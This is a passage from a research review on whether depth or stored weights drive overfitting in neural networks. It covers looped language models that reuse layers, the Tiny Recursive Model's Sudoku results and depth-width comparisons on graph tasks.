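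The formula does not cover transformers, and it counts behaviour on every possible input. The threshold networks' limit for labelling 50,000 training examples is a closer comparison. That limit is about 16 bits per weight, still several times what the transformers stored. Morris and colleagues also cite classical work in which networks with a single layer of weights store up to 2 bits per parameter. So there is no sign that, at equal size, narrow layers stop deep transformers from memorising.

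### Reusing layers when data are scarce

A language model can gain depth without gaining weights by applying the same layers repeatedly, as Eigen and colleagues' tied image networks do. Chen and colleagues did this with a middle group of layers, called the core. For example, if a model has eight layers, three of them in the core, and applies the core 12 times, each token passes through 5 + 12 × 3 = 41 layers, but the model stores the weights of only eight. Each pass starts from the result of the previous one, so the model can take more steps towards an answer, but each extra step adds computing time.

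When models trained on the repeated 100 million tokens, each additional loop lowered their loss on new text, up to the maximum of 12 tested. Models with more loops could grow larger before they overfit. The best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest computing budget to about seven at the largest. Adding loops took 2.2 times less computation to match the best loss from enlarging a standard model, even when the researchers tuned the larger models' weight decay. When models trained on fresh text instead, the best number of loops stayed between one and two.

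This comparison increases the number of steps while keeping weights, width and data the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting depends on how many weights a model stores rather than how many layers it executes. Their evidence is that larger models needed more weight decay, whereas extra loops hardly changed the best amount. When they gave each pass its own weights, the added depth brought no advantage over a well-tuned standard model, so the benefit came from sharing weights. Sharing does not guarantee that benefit, since the tied image networks began to overfit at eight layers.

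Looping does not seem to help a model store more information, either. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter with and without looping.

The Tiny Recursive Model applies the same idea to puzzles. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained it on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 shuffled versions of each, and tested it on 423,000 others. The model keeps a proposed solution and a set of working values. In each round, a two-layer network runs three cycles, each updating the working values six times and then the solution once. One round executes 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, and the model can take up to 16 rounds to improve its answer.

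| Version | Parameters | Layers executed per round | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| Four layers, with half as many working updates | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |
| Separate two-layer networks for working values and solution | 10 million | 42 | 82.4% |
| Two layers, fewer repetitions | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |

Test accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points when the network went from two layers to four. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting but gives no training accuracies to confirm it, and says that no theory supports the suspicion. The four-layer version also has twice as many weights, so the comparison does not isolate depth. Using two separate networks, which doubles the weights without changing the number of layers executed, lowered accuracy by 5 points. Much of the 7.9-point drop may therefore come from the extra weights.

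With the number of weights fixed at 5 million, more repetition raised accuracy from 73.7% with 12 layers per round to 81.9% with 20 and 87.4% with 42, but accuracy fell to 84.2% with 72.

Reusing layers also worked well in other Sudoku experiments. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), two transformers that reuse their layers solved 51.4% and 48.4% of the hard puzzles, while an ordinary one solved almost none. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) compared reusing layers with adding separate ones. Five passes through six layers, with 10.6 million parameters, gave 98.0% valid solutions, and 30 separate layers, with 53.1 million parameters, gave 97.2%. The difference is small, but the model with reused layers had only a fifth of the parameters.

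A recursive model can also lose accuracy because of training details unrelated to its size or depth. The Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy on Sudoku collapses late in training. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) avoided this with a simplified version that used the same data, number of parameters and computation, and whose best accuracy was 3.8 points higher.

*Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) tests ordinary depth more directly. It compares transformers with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40, all trained for 100 passes over the data. Training loss and test performance were about the same for all of them, so depth had no noticeable effect on overfitting. The models are very small, and the tasks are artificial problems about networks of points and links. No study seems to have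 made the same comparison for language models trained on repeated text, with the same number of weights, the same data and separate weights in every layer.
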